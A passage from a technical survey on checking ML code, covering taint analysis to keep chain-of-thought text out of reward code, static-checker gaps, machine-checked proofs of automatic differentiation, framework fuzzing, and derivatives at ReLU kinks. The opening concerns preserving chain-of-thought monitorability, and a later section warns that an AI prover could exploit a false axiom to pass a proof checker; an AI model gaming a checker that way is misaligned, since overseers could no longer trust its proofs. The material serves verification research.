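Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally broke the requirement that the reward not depend on the chain of thought. This requirement is a case of what security researchers call non-interference, which means that changing a program's secret input never changes its public output. Here the chain of thought is the secret input and the reward is the public output. Both groups of leakage researchers use the same concept to describe independent test data. Neither group deals with reward code, so applying their methods to it is an extrapolation.

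The reward problem is easier in one respect. Urban and colleagues point out that an ordinary information-flow analysis would have to run again for each part of the data, because any row might be the one that leaks. In reward code, the secret input is always the chain of thought, so one analysis should be enough.

A suitable method is taint analysis, which marks the secret input as tainted, along with everything the program calculates from it. *Information flow based defensive chain for data leakage detection and prevention* (2021) describes the static version as a search through a graph of dependencies between variables. If a path leads from the chain of thought to the reward, the analyser reports it. Consider this function:

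```python
def reward(task, output):
    answer = output.split(END_OF_THOUGHT)[-1]
    return grader(task, answer)
```

The model produces its chain of thought and its answer as one string, `output`, with a marker between them. The function cuts the string at each marker and sends the last piece, `answer`, to the grader. A simple taint analysis marks `output` as tainted, so it also marks `answer` as tainted and raises an alarm even when the function works as intended. The programmer could declare that the cut removes the taint, but it doesn't always do so. If the model reaches its length limit before it writes the marker, `split` returns the whole string, and the grader receives the entire chain of thought. An analyser would have to reason about the contents of strings to find this error. A safer design separates the two texts when the model generates them and gives them different types, so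 that a type checker can reject any call that passes a chain of thought to the grader. The code that separates them still needs to be checked.

Large training systems add further difficulties:

- **Separate services.** The grader may run on another machine. An analyser that examines one program loses track of the data once the program sends them over a network or writes them to a file, unless the taint mark travels with them. Storage already caused trouble in the notebook study, where 3 of the 19 missed leaks involved models that the code had saved to or loaded from a file.
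- **Learned graders.** If the grader is a neural network, an analyser has to assume that its score depends on everything it receives. An instruction to ignore the chain of thought does not guarantee that the grader will, so the analyser must establish that the text never reaches it.
- **Indirect influence.** A program might subtract a point if `output` is longer than 10,000 characters. It never copies the chain of thought into the reward, but the reward still depends on its length. A taint analysis must follow conditions as well as assignments to detect this. If developers want such a penalty, they have to state it as an exception in the specification.

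Urban and colleagues allow for randomness by requiring that every result possible with one input is also possible with the other. Random graders require a stricter definition, in which each result also has the same probability with both inputs. If a grader gives full marks 90% of the time with one chain of thought and 10% with another, the possible results are the same, but training will favour the first.

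Non-interference is also defined with the answer held fixed. But training favours chains of thought that lead to better answers, so it can change how a model reasons even if the reward code is correct.

Redwood Research's proposed test and OpenAI's detector both examine actual runs. Such checks avoid most of the difficulties with strings and separate services, because they observe what the grader receives or returns. But they can easily miss a fault that affects one attempt in 10,000, whereas a sound static analysis would check a rarely used branch like any other.

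### What general-purpose analysers miss

Many developers use general Python checkers, but these tools may have no rules for machine-learning libraries. *Demystifying API misuses in deep learning applications* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular checkers, mypy, pyright, pyre-check and pylint, on 143 API misuses collected from 39 TensorFlow projects. Together the checkers missed 137 of them, or 95.8%. Of the six they found, four came from opening a file in text mode for a standard Python function that needs binary data, and two were wrong argument types in calls to a project's own functions. The checkers found none of the 49 misuses of deep-learning libraries.

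The checkers were 2021 versions, so the result does not cover newer tools such as Pyrefly. It also does not show that static analysis is unsuitable for these errors, because according to Yang, Liu and colleagues, the checkers only had information about some functions in the project and in Python's standard library. The specialised tools did better on their own problems partly because their developers had supplied such information by hand. For instance, the developers of the first notebook analyser read the documentation of five libraries to learn which functions combine rows. Someone has to update this information when a library changes.

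Of the 143 misuses, 132 (92.3%) crashed the program, so running the affected code would usually have revealed them. The other 11 caused memory leaks, conflicts between processes or slow execution. None was recorded as producing a wrong result, although API misuse can cause one, as when a programmer leaves out `zero_grad`. Like the earlier bug collections, this one favours crashes. A static rule for `zero_grad` would therefore not have improved the checkers' score in this study, even though it could catch an error that a short test run would probably miss.

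## How is automatic differentiation proved correct?

A correctness proof for automatic differentiation must show that applying the chain rule to one operation after another gives the true derivative for every program in some language, at all inputs and all weights. Several such proofs exist, and most use a short argument. The main difficulty in applying them to real frameworks is that they assume each elementary operation has a correct derivative rule and arithmetic involves no rounding.

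### Forward and reverse mode

Forward mode calculates with pairs called dual numbers. A pair (x, x′) holds a value and the rate at which it changes as one chosen input increases. Each operation has a rule for pairs:

(x, x′) + (y, y′) = (x + y, x′ + y′)

(x, x′) · (y, y′) = (x·y, x·y′ + x′·y)

sin(x, x′) = (sin x, x′ · cos x)

PyTorch uses reverse mode when the code calls `backward`. It goes back through the recorded operations and calculates how fast the final result changes with each intermediate value.

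*Fuzzing Automatic Differentiation in Deep-Learning Libraries* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) works through the forward and reverse modes for f = ln(x₁ · x₂) + sin x₁ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. The forward column below runs from top to bottom, and the reverse column from bottom to top.

| Step | Value | Forward: its derivative with respect to x₁ | Reverse: derivative of f with respect to it |
|---|---|---|---|
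| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.54 + 0.5 · 2 = 1.54 |
| x₂ | 2 | 0 | 0.5 · 1 = 0.5 |
| v₁ = x₁ · x₂ | 2 | 1 · 0 + 1 · 2 = 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| v₂ = ln v₁ | 0.69 | 2/2 = 1 | 1 |
| v₃ = sin x₁ | 0.84 | cos 1 = 0.54 | 1 |
| f = v₂ + v₃ | 1.53 | 1 + 0.54 = 1.54 | 1 |

Both modes give a derivative of 1.54 for x₁. The program uses x₁ twice, so reverse mode adds two contributions, 0.54 from the sine and 1 from the product. Reverse mode finds the derivative for x₂ in the same pass. Forward mode needs a second pass, starting from the pairs (1, 0) and (2, 1).

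In general, forward mode needs one pass per input and reverse mode needs one per output. The clothing classifier has 407,050 weights and a single loss, so forward mode would need 407,050 passes, while reverse mode needs one. Training therefore uses reverse mode, even though reverse mode has to store intermediate values in memory until the backward pass uses them.

### The theorem and the logical relation

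*Correctness of Automatic Differentiation via Diffeologies and Categorical Gluing* (Huot, Staton and Vákár, 2020) proves forward mode correct for a small functional language whose elementary operations are smooth, meaning they can be differentiated any number of times. Forward mode is treated as a translation that replaces every number in a program with a pair and every operation with its rule for pairs.

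Let t be a program that takes real numbers x₁, …, xₙ and returns a real number. Let f₁, …, fₙ be any smooth functions of one variable u, and let h(u) = t(f₁(u), …, fₙ(u)). The theorem is that the translated program, given the pairs (fᵢ(u), fᵢ′(u)), returns (h(u), h′(u)). To get the derivative with respect to x₁, set f₁(u) = u and keep the other functions constant, so that their derivatives are 0, as in the table.

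The theorem uses functions of u because a single pair of numbers is neither right nor wrong. The pair (9, 6) is correct if the 9 came from u² at u = 3, but wrong if it came from 3u, whose derivative is 3. The proof therefore defines a relation between functions of u in the original program and functions of u in the translated one. Such a definition, which has one clause for each kind of type, is called a logical relation:

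- **Numbers.** f is related to the pair (f, f′) and to nothing else.
- **Tuples.** Two tuples are related if their entries are related.
- **Functions.** Two functions are related if they turn related arguments into related results.

Huot and colleagues then show that every program is related to its translation. They go through the ways of building a program and assume in each case that the claim holds for the parts. For multiplication, suppose the two factors compute f and g. By assumption, their translations compute (f, f′) and (g, g′). The rule for pairs gives

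(f·g, f·g′ + f′·g),

and by the product rule of calculus the second entry is the derivative of f·g. That completes the case.

Suppose a programmer typed f·g′ + f′·g′ instead. With f(u) = g(u) = u, the faulty rule gives u + 1, but the derivative of u² is 2u. The two agree at u = 1, so a test at that point would pass. The proof must show that the expressions are equal for every u, so it would fail.

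The proof needs no calculation for composition, where one part of a program passes its result to another. The translated first part passes a related result to the translated second part, which by assumption also produces a related result. The chain rule appears only in the rules for elementary operations, for example as the factor x′ in the rule for the sine.

### Functions, loops and memory

Programmers often build networks with functions that take other functions as arguments, such as one that turns a neuron into a layer. Calculus has no standard derivative for these higher-order functions, but the translation does not require one. For example, a function that applies its argument twice turns the squaring function into x⁴. Its translated version applies the translated squaring function twice, which takes (3, 1) to (9, 6) and then to (81, 108). The second number, 108, is the derivative of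 x⁴ at 3.

The proof needs a space that can contain functions. No space with a fixed number of dimensions is large enough, because polynomials alone can have any number of independent coefficients. Huot and colleagues use diffeological spaces, which are sets with a chosen collection of smooth maps into them. A higher-order function counts as smooth if it sends smooth functions to smooth functions. Smooth higher-order functions can therefore appear anywhere inside a program with real inputs and outputs without invalidating the theorem.

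Reverse mode is harder to treat in this way because the derivatives flow against the direction of the program. *CHAD* (2021), short for Combinatory Homomorphic Automatic Differentiation, presents a translation in which each piece of code returns its result together with a function that carries derivatives back. For multiplication, the two parts are

x·y and w ↦ (w·y, w·x),

where w is the derivative of the final result with respect to the product. In the example above, w = 0.5 gives the contributions 1 and 0.5. Once someone has chosen the derivatives of the elementary operations, the structure of the language determines the rest of the translation. A logical relation again supplies the proof. *CHAD for Expressive Total Languages* (2021) extends it to data such as lists and to values that can take one of several forms.

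"Total" means that every program in the language finishes, which general loops do not guarantee. For example, a loop that doubles x until it exceeds 100 takes six doublings to get from x = 3 to 192, so its derivative there is 2⁶ = 64. From x = 0 it runs forever. A correct translation must produce a program that computes the derivative at x = 3 and runs forever at x = 0. *Freely generated categorical structures and automatic differentiation* (Lucatelli Nunes, 2026) describes a version of CHAD for programs with such loops. The differentiated program finishes on the same inputs as the original and computes the correct derivative there, but this version does not cover higher-order functions. For dual numbers, Lucatelli Nunes and Vákár have a proof that allows both general recursion and higher-order functions.

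When a program makes random choices, its expected output can depend on the input through the probabilities of those choices. For example, if a program returns 10 with probability q(m) and 0 otherwise, both possible outputs are constants with derivative zero, but the expected output has derivative 10 · q′(m). *Backpropagation for Effectful Languages I* (Simm, Lucatelli Nunes and Vákár, 2026) extends CHAD to programs with finitely many random outcomes by also passing derivatives back through the probabilities.

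All these translations produce a new program before anything runs. PyTorch instead records operations during the run and adds contributions to stored gradients, so a proof about it must account for changes in memory. In the example, the stored derivative for x₁ changes from 0.54 to 1.54. The proof has to state what each memory cell should contain at every stage and show that no other code overwrites it. *Verifying an Effect-Handler-Based Define-By-Run Reverse-Mode AD Library* (de Vilhena and Pottier, 2021) gives such a proof for a small library, checked by a proof assistant. The proof uses separation logic, which describes the parts of memory that a piece of code may use. The library differentiates a program while it runs, as PyTorch does, but the paper leaves more realistic systems to future work.

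### Machine-checked proofs from 2025 and 2026

The first proofs about CHAD did not bound its running time, so a correct derivative could still take too long to compute. Smeding and Vákár's *Efficient CHAD* (2023) shows how to make the algorithm efficient, but such changes can introduce errors, so the new algorithm needs its own proof. Meijs's *Formal Correctness Proofs for Efficient CHAD* (2025) gives a proof in the proof assistant Agda for a language without higher-order functions. It also extends the algorithm to higher-order functions but leaves most of that proof for later. The Agda proof takes the properties of mathematical differentiation as postulates, which Agda accepts without proof.

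*Correctness Meets Performance From Agda to Futhark* (2025) also starts from Agda and translates a reverse-mode framework into Futhark, a fast array language. Its tensors are index-safe, so a program cannot read outside an array. This guarantee is useful but weaker than a proof that the derivative is correct.

Shahin (2026), in *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean*, proves each derivative separately instead of proving the differentiation program correct, much as translation validation does for compilers. His Lean command takes a function and returns its derivative, a condition on the input, and a proof that the derivative is correct wherever the condition holds. For ln(3/x), it combines the rules for logarithms and quotients from Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and returns

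((0·x − 3·1)/x²) / (3/x),

which equals −1/x, with the condition that x and 3/x are not zero.

The command succeeded on all 500 randomly generated test functions, with a median time of 0.18 seconds. One of the proofs is valid but applies to no input, because its condition requires a product with the factor 84 + (−84) to be non-zero. The command handles only functions of one variable, so it can't yet differentiate the loss of a network.

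*Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4*, an online book, covers the layers that networks actually use. The book has machine-checked proofs of the backward pass for dense layers, convolution, normalisation and attention, among others. Many of them rely on a shortcut. Softmax, for instance, turns ten scores into ten probabilities p, so its derivatives form a 10 × 10 table. But if vᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pᵢ, the derivative for score i is simply

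pᵢ · (vᵢ − Σ_k p_k v_k),

and the program never has to build the table. The book's networks train on a GPU. The proofs establish the formulas, while the compiler that produces the GPU code is ordinary unproved software. George and colleagues prove a theorem about reverse mode for whole computation graphs in TorchLean.

### Certigrad

Certigrad, which Selsam, Liang and Dill presented in 2017, was the first machine-learning system with a machine-checked proof of this kind. It calculates gradients for models that use random sampling during training.

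One such model is the variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct pictures. An encoder turns a picture into a probability distribution, the program draws a short code from that distribution, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. The loss is an average over all possible draws. Computing this average exactly is usually impractical, so the program makes one draw and calculates a gradient from it. This gradient is random, and it is unbiased if its average over all draws equals the gradient of the loss.

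For example, suppose z comes from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the loss is z². The average loss is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ. The program can compute z as θ + e, where e has mean 0, and differentiate (θ + e)² to get 2(θ + e). If θ = 3, a draw of e = 0.5 gives 7 and a draw of e = −0.5 gives 5. The average over all draws is 6, which is the true gradient.

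Selsam and colleagues wrote the system in Lean and proved that, for every graph g of operations and every parameter θ,

E[bprop(g, θ, X)] = ∇_θ E[cost(g, X)].

Here E is the average over random draws, X contains the values at all nodes of the graph in one run, cost adds up the values at the final nodes, and bprop is Certigrad's gradient code. The theorem has four preconditions:

- Every node has its own identifier, and each final node holds a single number.
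- Certain nodes are differentiable whatever the random draws turn out to be.
- All the averages in the theorem exist.
- Differentiating an average gives the same result as averaging the derivatives.

No algorithm can decide for every model whether all four hold. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that proves them for typical models, and used it on the autoencoder.

They began with gradient code that always returned zero, and used the unfinished proof to work out what it should return. This gave them a simple but slow version. They then wrote a faster one that stores intermediate results, and tried to prove the two equivalent. The new code was short, but it contained two errors, one conceptual and one syntactic. Both made the proof fail in a way that showed how to fix them. Working on the proofs also revealed that the specification was missing preconditions.

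Selsam and colleagues also proved that two ways of rewriting a model leave its loss unchanged. One replaces z by θ + e, as above, and the other replaces a randomly sampled part of the loss with an exact formula. Programmers usually derive such formulas by hand. In one example, the programmer has written σ² − μ² instead of σ² + μ², a mistake that a test with μ = 0 would not reveal.

Certigrad's developers tested whether the proof made the system slow by training an autoencoder on pictures of handwritten digits in both Certigrad and TensorFlow, using two processor cores. The loss fell at the same rate, and Certigrad took 7% longer per pass through the data. The proof adds nothing to the running time because it needs to be checked only once. Most of the running time went into multiplying matrices, which Certigrad left to an existing library. The experiment used one small model and no GPU, so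 it doesn't show how a proved system would compare on today's hardware.

The guarantee depends on several things that Selsam and colleagues did not prove:

- **The mathematics.** They assumed the basic properties of real numbers, integrals and derivatives as axioms. One false axiom can ruin everything. If x/x = 1 holds even for x = 0, then 0 = 0 · (0/0) = (0 · 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1, and from 0 = 1 one can prove any statement. Their own first draft had axioms with missing preconditions, which they later corrected.
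- **The matrix library.** The theorem covers operations defined in Lean, but the program runs those of the C++ library Eigen, with some C++ code to connect the two.
- **The execution.** Lean's virtual machine must run the program correctly, and the random number generator must produce the distributions that the theorem describes.
- **The numbers.** The theorem is about real numbers, and the program uses floating-point numbers.

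The last gap, between real and floating-point arithmetic, is the most important in practice. Lean's correction of the derivative of ln(1 + eˣ), described earlier, was eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which is right for every real x. But at x = 100, eˣ is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the processor calculates infinity divided by infinity and returns NaN. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) gives the correct answer, 1 to within rounding. Because the two formulas are equal for every real x, the theorem can't distinguish a program that uses one from a program that uses the other.

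Even with perfect arithmetic, the theorem would establish little about the trained autoencoder. It does not limit how far a single gradient can be from the average, so an unbiased gradient can still be too noisy to be useful. It also does not show that training reduces the loss or that the trained model reconstructs new pictures well. Like any proof about gradients, it takes the loss as given.

### What testing found in real frameworks

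Yang, Tu and colleagues tested the differentiation code of PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and OneFlow with their fuzzer, NablaFuzz, a tool that automatically generates large numbers of inputs. For each framework function, it took inputs from sources such as the frameworks' own tests and made 1,000 variations of them.

A fuzzer needs a way to recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. NablaFuzz calculates each result in several ways and looks for disagreement. First it runs the function alone, in forward mode and in reverse mode, and compares the outputs. Then it compares the gradients from the two modes with a numerical estimate,

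(f(x + ε) − f(x − ε)) / 2ε,

where ε is a small number. If all of these agree, it can apply the same checks to the gradient function itself, which tests second derivatives.

NablaFuzz found 173 bugs. Developers had confirmed 144 of them when the paper appeared, and 107 of those were in differentiation code: 46 only in reverse mode, 14 only in forward mode and 47 in both. Some examples:

| Function | Fault |
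|---|---|
| PyTorch `trace`, which adds up a matrix's diagonal | For a 4 × 2 matrix, the reverse-mode gradient treated three entries as part of the diagonal instead of two |
| PyTorch `rrelu`, a variant of ReLU | With certain settings, reverse mode gave a gradient of 0 where the numerical estimate was 1 |
| JAX `pow`, which computes aᵇ | At a = 2 and b = 0, one of the second derivatives was 2 instead of 0.5 |
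| JAX `dynamic_index_in_dim`, which selects an entry | With an index outside the array, the function returned 1 when run alone and 4 during differentiation |

Developers gave the `rrelu` and `pow` bugs high priority and fixed them at once. All four faults could have produced wrong numbers without a crash.

These results show a gap in the proofs about dual numbers and CHAD. Those theorems assume a correct derivative for each elementary operation and prove that the translation combines them correctly. But PyTorch had 1,592 functions in the version tested, many with their own derivative code, and the faults in `trace` and `rrelu` were in such code. If the formula for `trace` is wrong, the theorems are still true but don't apply to programs that use `trace`. The Lean proofs for individual layers address this gap, but only for a small share of the functions.

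NablaFuzz tests the code that people run, with floating-point numbers and compiled libraries, which none of the proofs cover completely. But it tests functions one at a time, so it can miss errors that occur only when a program combines them. All its inputs together ran only 26% of PyTorch's C++ code, although not all of PyTorch's C++ code is related to differentiation. NablaFuzz also needs a tolerance for rounding, and about 19% of its reports were false alarms. Without filters for rounding problems and for points where no derivative exists, 67% of the gradient reports would have been false.

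In one case, the two modes gave 0.344 and 0.375 for the same derivative in a 16-bit number format. JAX's developers rejected the report because they had deliberately given up precision for speed. To prove such code correct, someone would have to specify how large an error is acceptable.

### Proofs written with AI

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published an AI-written proof that the differentiation code in PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX is correct. Shahin's command finds its proofs automatically, but it does so by a conventional search through known theorems, without a language model.

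Selsam and colleagues report that proving Certigrad correct substantially increased their workload. An AI system could take over much of that work, since the proof checker would reject any faulty step. But the mechanised proofs so far cover programs and formulas written for those proofs, whereas PyTorch's developers wrote most of its differentiation code in C++ for speed. Before an AI could prove anything about that code, someone would have to describe mathematically what the C++ does and specify what each of its many functions should do.

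AI would also make mistakes in axioms and specifications more dangerous. Selsam and colleagues argued that a well-meaning developer is extremely unlikely to exploit a missing precondition by accident. That argument is weaker for a system that searches for any proof the checker will accept, because a contradiction such as 0 = 1 would give the shortest proof of every theorem. People would therefore still have to read the axioms and theorem statements, even if not the proofs. Part of this checking can be automated. Shahin suggests also requiring a proof that at least one input meets the conditions, which would have exposed his one useless certificate.

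## What does automatic differentiation return where no derivative exists?

The proofs about dual numbers and CHAD assume smooth operations, but ReLU is not smooth. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so it has no derivative at zero. A framework still has to return some number there, and PyTorch and TensorFlow return 0. For ReLU alone this does no harm, since no correct derivative exists. In a larger program, the same choice can produce a wrong derivative at a point where the whole program has one.

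### Wrong derivatives of x

Consider relu(x) − relu(−x). One of the two terms is always zero, and the result is x for every x, so the derivative is always 1. Let s be the number that the framework uses for relu′(0). At x = 0, the chain rule gives

s · 1 − s · (−1) = 2s.

This is correct for s = 1/2, but other ways of computing x need a different s. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so relu(relu(x)) − relu(−x) also equals x. At x = 0, the chain rule gives s² + s for this program.

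| relu′(0) | Derivative of relu(x) − relu(−x) at 0 | Derivative of relu(relu(x)) − relu(−x) at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

Between 0 and 1, the second program needs s to be about 0.618, so no single choice is correct for both.

Branches can cause the same problem without any ReLU:

```python
def f(x):
    if x == 0:
        return 5 * x
    return x
```

This function also returns x for every x. At x = 0 the framework records only the multiplication by 5, so it returns a derivative of 5. This program is contrived, but programmers do use such branches to avoid dividing by zero. For example, (eˣ − 1)/x approaches 1 as x approaches 0, so a programmer might return the constant 1 when x is 0. The function's derivative there is 1/2, but the framework returns 0 because the branch returns a constant.

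The claim about the clothing classifier was that its computed gradient equals the derivative wherever a derivative exists. Automatic differentiation does not guarantee this for programs in general, even with exact arithmetic.

### Do such points almost never occur?

The usual defence is that a program almost never evaluates a function exactly at a point where it has no derivative. A set of inputs has measure zero if a random draw from a continuous distribution, such as a normal distribution, has probability zero of falling in it. Single points have measure zero, and so do lines in a plane. ReLU is differentiable almost everywhere, which means that the inputs where it has no derivative have measure zero.

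Lee, Yu and colleagues show in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (2020) that this defence is incomplete. A network passes the result of one function to the next, so an inner function may always receive the one value where it has no derivative, even when the network's own input is random.

In the simplest example, f(x) = 1/2 for every x, and g(y) = relu(y − 1/2) + 1/2. The composition g(f(x)) is always 1/2, so its derivative is 0. But at every x, the chain rule multiplies f′(x) by g′(1/2), which does not exist because g has a kink at 1/2.

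Because f′(x) is 0 here, any finite value for g′(1/2) gives the correct result, but an infinite value does not. Lee and colleagues found that TensorFlow and PyTorch returned infinity for the derivative of √x at 0. When differentiating √(x · 0), the frameworks therefore multiplied 0 by infinity and got NaN for every x, even though the function is constant and its derivative is 0.

Another of their counterexamples shows that composing two continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere need not give a third:

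1. Start with the numbers from 0 to 1. Remove an interval of length 1/6 from the middle, then one of length 1/18 from the middle of each remaining piece, then 1/54, and so on. The removed intervals have a total length of 1/2. Call what remains A. It contains no interval, but it still has measure 1/2.
2. Do the same with lengths of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. The removed intervals now have a total length of 1, so the remaining set, B, has measure zero.
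3. Let f be a continuous function that squeezes A onto B.
4. Let g be zero on B, with an arch over each removed interval. An arch from step k is 2⁻ᵏ high and 3⁻ᵏ wide, so later arches are steeper, and g has no derivative at any point of B.

The function f is differentiable almost everywhere, and so is g, because B has measure zero. But g(f(x)) has no derivative at any x in A, which makes up half of all inputs.

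A variation on this example shows that filling in the missing derivatives is not enough. With the same f and a different g, f′(x) is 0 at almost every point x of A, but the derivative of the composition there is 2. The chain rule multiplies g′ by f′(x), so it gives 0 whatever number a framework uses for g′.

No framework offers functions like these, but a correctness proof that assumes only differentiability almost everywhere would have to cover them, and would therefore fail.

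### Differentiating the formula in use

Lee and colleagues therefore use a stronger property, piecewise analyticity under analytic partition (PAP). An analytic function has derivatives of every order and equals its Taylor series near each point. Polynomials, eˣ and the sine are examples. A function is PAP if it meets two conditions:

- Its inputs fall into a finite or countable number of pieces, and inequalities between analytic functions define the boundaries.
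- On each piece, the function follows an analytic formula that remains valid slightly beyond the edges.

An analytic function on a connected region is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The boundaries between pieces therefore have measure zero, which rules out the counterexamples built from A and B.

On each piece, an intensional derivative of a PAP function equals the derivative of that piece's formula. It depends on the choice of pieces and formulas, so one function can have several intensional derivatives. If ReLU is written as 0 for x ≤ 0 and x for x > 0, its intensional derivative at 0 is 0. If the point 0 instead has its own piece, with the formula 5x, the function is still ReLU, but its intensional derivative at 0 is 5.

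Intensional derivatives exist at every input and always obey the chain rule. At any given x, the program uses one formula for f and one for g. Both are analytic around the points where the program evaluates them, so the ordinary chain rule applies.

The main theorem concerns programs made of constants, inputs, elementary operations and branches of the form "if e > 0":

If every elementary operation is PAP and the framework uses an intensional derivative for each, automatic differentiation computes an intensional derivative of the whole program at every input. That intensional derivative equals the ordinary derivative except on a set of measure zero.

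The theorem covers both forward and reverse mode. It also explains why the framework returns 0 as the derivative of relu(x) − relu(−x) at x = 0. Both ReLUs use the formula 0 there, so the framework differentiates 0 − 0 instead of x.

Lee and colleagues knew of no elementary operation in practical use that is not PAP. The square root is PAP, but the infinite derivative that the frameworks use for it at 0 is not an intensional derivative, which violates the theorem's second condition. If the frameworks used 0 instead, they would differentiate √(x · 0) correctly.

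Mazza and Pagani (2020), in *Automatic Differentiation in PCF*, prove a similar theorem for a functional language with recursion and higher-order functions that can express any computation. They also show that if the only elementary operations are constants, addition and multiplication, every failure is at a zero of one of a countable list of polynomials, none of which is zero everywhere. In the branch program above, the polynomial is x. The list can be infinite because a recursive program can perform any number of tests, but a countable union of sets of measure zero still has measure zero.

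Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, changed the algorithm instead. Theirs picks a random direction. When a branch tests a value that is exactly zero, the algorithm takes the side the program would take if the input moved slightly in that direction. For relu(x) − relu(−x) at 0, moving right gives the first ReLU a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0, so the derivative is 1 − 0 · (−1) = 1. Moving left swaps the slopes, and the derivative is 0 − 1 · (−1) = 1.

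Kakade and Lee's theorem uses the Clarke subdifferential, a standard substitute for the derivative at a kink. This set contains the limits of the derivatives at nearby points and all weighted averages of those limits. At 0, it contains every number from 0 to 1 for ReLU, but only 1 for the function f(x) = x. Under certain conditions on the program, Kakade and Lee's algorithm returns an element of this set at every input with probability 1. This guarantee is stronger than correctness almost everywhere, but Lee and colleagues point out that existing frameworks do not use the algorithm.

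### What the theorems imply for training

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient method and deep learning*, use conservative fields to describe what the frameworks compute in a way that suits the study of training. A conservative field assigns a set of candidate derivatives to each point. When the weights move along a path, the dot product of their velocity with each candidate at the current point must equal the loss's rate of change at almost every moment.

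Take the function f(x) = x, and let the candidate derivatives be 1 everywhere except at zero, where they are 0, 1 and 5. A path that crosses zero spends no time there. A path that rests at zero has velocity 0, so every candidate gives the correct rate of change, 0. The wrong candidates therefore don't affect the computed change in the function along any path. Bolte and Pauwels call a set of candidates with this property a conservative field, and they prove that both forward and reverse mode compute elements of one.

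*Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) applies this theory to training ReLU networks. With exact arithmetic, and for almost all starting weights and learning rates, training never reaches a point where the choice of relu′(0) matters, so every gradient it uses is the true one.

Starting weights need to be random, because a programmer who sets them to exactly zero can choose a point where the computed derivative is wrong, which a random start would almost surely avoid. For example, let the loss be (relu(w) − relu(−w) − 1)²/2, which equals (w − 1)²/2 and is lowest at w = 1. If training starts at w = 0 and the framework takes relu′(0) to be 0, the computed gradient is (0 − 1) · 0 = 0, and w never changes. The true derivative there is −1. From w = 0.001, the framework computes the correct derivative of −0.999, and training moves w towards 1.

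The learning rate matters for a similar reason. With the loss w²/2 and a learning rate of 1, a single update sets the weight to exactly 0 whatever its starting value, so the randomness of the initialization is lost.

### When the weights are floating-point numbers

A 32-bit format has about 4.3 billion values, so the set of all weights that a computer can represent is finite. Every finite set has measure zero. A theorem that permits errors on a set of measure zero could therefore still hold even if automatic differentiation were wrong at every weight the program could have.

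A useful guarantee requires counting representable weights instead. *What Does Automatic Differentiation Compute for Neural Networks?* (Park, Chun and Lee, 2024) summarises a 2023 result by Lee, Park and Aiken. For many networks, automatic differentiation gives the ordinary derivative at nearly all representable weight settings, but if a network has too many kinks, it can fail to do so at nearly all of them.

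The classifier shows why the number of kinks matters. Each of its 512 ReLUs receives a sum that includes its own bias. If all the other weights are fixed, at most one value of that bias makes the sum exactly zero. A 16-bit format has 65,536 bit patterns, so each ReLU is at its kink for at most about one setting in 65,536. For a single picture, the share of settings that put any of the 512 ReLUs at its kink is therefore at most 512/65,536, or 0.8%. For a batch of 64 pictures, the bound rises to 50%. With 32-bit weights, it is less than 0.001% for the same batch.

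This count assumes exact arithmetic. Rounding can produce more zeros, as it did with (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000. If a ReLU receives such a zero instead of a positive number, the framework uses relu′(0) where the correct slope is 1.

Biases also help in another way. Lee, Park and Aiken proved that if a network has them, automatic differentiation is correct at every weight setting where the network has a derivative. To see why, add a bias to each half of the earlier example:

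relu(w + b₁) − relu(−w + b₂).

When w and both biases are zero, the framework still returns 0 for the derivative with respect to w. This is now the limit of true derivatives at nearby settings. For example, if both biases are −0.001, both ReLUs receive negative inputs around w = 0, so the function is flat there and its true derivative is 0. The framework's answer also no longer conflicts with a true derivative at the all-zero setting, because the function of all three parameters has a kink there and so has no derivative.

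Park and colleagues extended this work to networks closer to those in use. If every ReLU has its own bias and the batch contains one example, the framework always returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential. This guarantee can fail without biases, or with larger batches for functions that have two kinks, such as ReLU6 (ReLU capped at 6). PyTorch uses a derivative of 0 at both of ReLU6's kinks.

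Suppose a layer adds one trainable bias b to two fixed inputs, 0 and 6, and the loss is relu6(b) + relu6(b + 6). Just above b = 0, the first term rises and the second is constant. Just below, the first is constant and the second rises. The loss is b + 6 on both sides, so its derivative at b = 0 is 1. PyTorch returns 0 because it uses a slope of 0 at both of relu6's kinks, which is the slope from the left at the first kink and from the right at the second. It would return the correct derivative here if it used the slope from the same side at both kinks. Ordinary ReLU has only one kink, so this inconsistency cannot arise. In ReLU networks with biases and no max pooling, automatic differentiation returns an element of the Clarke subdifferential for any batch size, even if several neurons share a bias, as they do in convolutional networks.

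Max pooling replaces each small window of values with the largest one, and has a kink wherever two values tie for the maximum. Park and colleagues found a case with max pooling where automatic differentiation does not return a Clarke element, but also a condition that guarantees one and that a program can check at each training step. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, and the condition held at every step, even though ties were common. In ResNet18, ties that could have affected the result occurred in about 3,900 of 7,820 steps.

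### How much the choice affects training

Bertoin and colleagues measured how often the choice of relu′(0) changes a gradient. They drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with four hidden layers and compared the gradients for relu′(0) = 0 and relu′(0) = 1 on images of handwritten digits. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, did a similar experiment with max pooling. When values tie for the maximum, frameworks assign the whole derivative to the first, and Boustany compared this rule with one that divides the derivative equally among them. The max-pooling figures count only differences above a threshold, to exclude ordinary rounding.

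| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight settings at which relu′(0) changed the gradient of at least one batch | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| Weight settings at which the max-pooling rule did so | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Batches that the max-pooling rule affected | 100% | 47% | 0% |

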